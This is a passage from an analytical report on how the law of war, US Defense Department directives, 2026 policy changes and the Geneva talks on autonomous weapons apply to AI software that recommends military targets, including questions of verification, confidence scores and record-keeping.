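Russia, Ukraine, China and Britain have joined the Protocol. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. The Protocol mainly covers wars between states, so it would not govern most US strikes on armed groups even if Washington ratified it. But distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions are also rules of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The United States and Israel accept all three as binding, although they dispute some details.

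The duty to verify depends on what "feasible" means. A protocol on mines to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military ones. Britain used nearly the same words when it joined Additional Protocol I. Lawyers therefore judge a commander by the information reasonably available at the time, so hitting the wrong building is not automatically a violation.

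### A recommendation without reasons

Suppose a program recommends a strike on a workshop and gives it a score of 0.9, but the reviewing officer can't see why. That alone doesn't make the strike unlawful. Article 57 doesn't require software to show the basis for its recommendations. Commanders have long acted on reports from informants whose names they didn't know, and the Ukrainians who received coordinates from Wiesbaden didn't know how the Americans had found the targets.

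The officer must still verify the target. If a drone is free and the workshop will still be there tomorrow, staff can watch who comes and goes, so a decision based on the score alone would be hard to defend. If the target is a launcher about to fire, the officer may only have time to look at the video.

The confidence score's value as evidence depends on how the software was tested. In the Air Force trial of 2021, a model gave high confidence scores even though most of its answers were wrong. An officer who doesn't know how the software performed in similar conditions can't tell how much weight to give a score of 0.9. It's less clear whether the duty also covers the person who set the threshold for showing a target. That person affects thousands of decisions but may have set the threshold months before anyone planned an attack.

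Under Article 50 of the Protocol, forces must also treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The article sets no percentage for doubt, and Britain declared on joining that the rule applies only to substantial doubt that remains after verification. Even a well-calibrated score of 0.9 leaves a one in ten chance of error. The officer, not the engineers who built the software, has to make the legal judgement of whether that is substantial doubt.

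Ranking can also combine two questions that the law keeps separate, whether someone is a lawful target and what killing him would achieve. A program might multiply the chance that a target is genuine by its military value. A commander worth 10 points with a 30 percent chance of being correctly identified would then score 3 and rank above a fighter worth 2 points with a 95 percent chance, who would score 1.9. The law requires staff to establish first that someone is a lawful target, and a high value can't make up for a weak identification. No military has published enough about its ranking to show whether its software combines the questions this way.

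It is harder to judge whether a review was long enough, because the law sets no minimum time that would rule out even the 20 seconds reported for Lavender. Unlike an air-defence crew, a headquarters working through a list can choose to attack fewer targets, which weakens its claim that further checks weren't feasible. Its lawyers could fairly reply that delay may lead to the deaths of their own soldiers, and that the legal definition of "feasible" includes military considerations.

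Software may also make more checks feasible. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes an idea for software that would compare proposed targets with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. A headquarters that had such a tool but didn't use it would struggle to argue that it had done everything feasible. Such a check might matter most for buildings that have changed use since an analyst wrote the target file.

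### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets by itself once activated. The Pentagon permits such weapons but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

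The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon unless it is exempt. SOFREP's *DOD on killer AI robots* explains that one review comes before formal development and another before fielding, and that the deputy secretary of defense can waive either in cases of urgent military need. Laboratory work and early experiments don't need the reviews. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, who also co-wrote the experiments on automation bias, was in charge of the revision. DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, reported that an unnamed official called the result "a clarification, not a major change".

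Software that only recommends targets probably falls outside the Pentagon's senior review. The closest category in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) is the semi-autonomous weapon system, which engages only targets that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may identify possible targets, point them out to an operator and rank them by priority. The Pentagon requires testing for these weapons but normally no senior review.

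The directive is also about weapon systems, whereas MSS is a software platform that headquarters staff use. The directive applies if a missile launcher's own computer ranks targets for its crew, but arguably not if MSS sends the crew a similar ranking. The crew could make the same mistake with either ranking. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) proposes updating the existing definitions, because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

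### Revisions in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). This policy underlies the dispute over Anthropic's two limits. If suppliers can't set their own limits, only the law and the Pentagon's internal policy restrict its use of the models. Liang reads the order as implying that officials would reassess some of the earlier internal restraints.

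In April the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting manual without announcing it. The public can read only the 2018 edition, which the military has since revised at least twice. Bloomberg reporters saw the new edition. Its chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person starts an action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The manual also says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

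The same manual warns staff not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't provide them. The chapter describes a possible future and does not authorise anything now. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but didn't define "critical".

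President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. Public signs of the update are hard to find, though the Pentagon may have issued it without an announcement.

The memorandum requires tests of reliability and makes commanders accountable for protecting Americans' free speech, privacy and civil liberties. It mentions foreign civilians only in the opening section, as people whom precise operations can help spare. It also cancelled a Biden-era memorandum and its guidance, which had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. That restriction was probably the closest the US government had come to a rule written for targeting software that advises people.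 The classified annex that Trump ordered may contain a similar rule, but the public can't check.

### The Senate's draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed stricter rules in June, in its draft of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2027. Liang reports that the systems it covers would have to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control. The Pentagon would also have to keep records of "target selection data and logic" and collect reports of failures and near misses. Its testing office would check that the systems work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

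The draft's rules cover both autonomous weapons and military AI, so the duty to keep records might extend to MSS, depending on the final definitions. If it did, someone investigating a death like that of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the student killed in Iraq in February 2024, could find out whether software had proposed the target.

The Senate committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and Republicans accepted text that came largely from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, telling it to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind. The two chambers had not yet agreed on a final act when National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described Hegseth's order of 30 September to plan a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027.

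### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the CCW, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines. It has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. A group of government experts had a mandate to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (CCW 2025), meaning that states had not agreed whether it would be binding.

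The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a person intervening. Because of the "and", this description excludes software that identifies and selects a target but leaves the attack to a person. An agreement based on this wording would have little effect on Lavender or MSS, however strict it was. It could affect a Ukrainian drone that selected a truck as its target after losing contact with its pilot.

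Support for negotiations grew during 2026. At the experts' first session of the year, the number of states ready to negotiate on the draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The group adopted its final report on 4 September. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. The CCW has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of those states were not parties to it.

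The CCW's review conference met from 16 to 20 November and ran into the next morning. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the closed meetings. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies describe the same outcome. At the start of the week, a majority favoured negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft proposed only an instrument that might or might not be binding. Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by about half past three both were gone.

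The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts can recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. Campaigners called the mandate watered down. Both descriptions are fair, because the states agreed to write an instrument but kept the power to stop it from becoming law.

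Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules, which around 100 countries wanted fairly soon. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, Ukraine was among the states that supported or would have accepted a protocol, even though its forces have more use for self-steering drones than almost any others.

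Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now seek one elsewhere, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined either of those treaties, and they might also stay out of one on autonomous weapons.

A separate discussion in the General Assembly comes closer to covering software that only recommends targets. In a nonbinding resolution in December 2024, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. It also asked the UN secretary-general to collect states' views, particularly on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons.

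### The Red Cross and the case for existing law

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting the law of war, wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and restricts all others. After the November conference, the ICRC said that states had missed an opportunity.

The ICRC has not asked for a ban on software that advises people. In its paper on AI and machine learning in armed conflict, revised in 2021, it accepted that such tools might help commanders follow the law by collecting and analysing information faster. It also warned that relying too heavily on the tools' analysis could lead to worse decisions, particularly when the software is unpredictable, biased or unable to explain its results. The ICRC holds that the legal duties belong to people, so the software should support their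 judgement and not replace it. Users therefore need the time, training and information to disagree with a recommendation.

Governments that oppose a new treaty say existing law already covers these cases. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply whether an officer uses a paper map or an algorithm. The United States has argued at the Geneva talks that autonomous functions could reduce civilian harm, a benefit that a broad ban might prevent. The argument about existing law is quite strong for software that only recommends targets. Approving a strike on a family home after a cursory check can already be unlawful, so a new rule against it would add little.

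Article 57 doesn't specify how an army should test its software, what a reviewer must be able to see, or what records to keep. One army could test its software monthly and another never, and both could claim to do "everything feasible". A court would have to work out afterwards what the reviewer knew, probably without a log. More detailed rules could address these gaps without changing the law's basic principles. Some of the wording considered in Geneva, about clarifying and codifying existing law, pointed toward such rules, but it was written for autonomous weapons.

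### What armed forces must disclose

Existing and proposed U.S. and international rules mostly require armed forces to report to their own officials or legislators, not to the public.

| Rule | What somebody must examine, record or report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 36 | Whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be unlawful | The state itself, with no duty to publish |
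| Directive 3000.09 | Plans for autonomous weapons that meet no exemption | Senior Pentagon officials |
| US defence act for 2024 | Changes to Directive 3000.09, within 30 days | Congress's defence committees |
| US defence act for 2025 | Lethal autonomous weapons approved and deployed, every year until 2029 | Congress's defence committees |
| Senate committee's draft for 2027 | Data and logic behind target selection, plus failures and near misses | Pentagon records and an incident repository |

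Only the Senate's draft, which isn't law, might require a record of what a program recommended. The Pentagon's duties to report to Congress concern autonomous weapons, so it could comply without mentioning MSS. If the Pentagon has revised Directive 3000.09, the congressional committees should know, even if the public doesn't. The European Union's AI Act requires transparency for many civilian systems but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

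Armed forces have a fair reason to keep some of this secret. An enemy who learned that a program looks for people who often change phones would stop changing phones. But no rule in the table requires armed forces even to tell a bereaved family that software had proposed a target, though this would reveal very little about how the software works.
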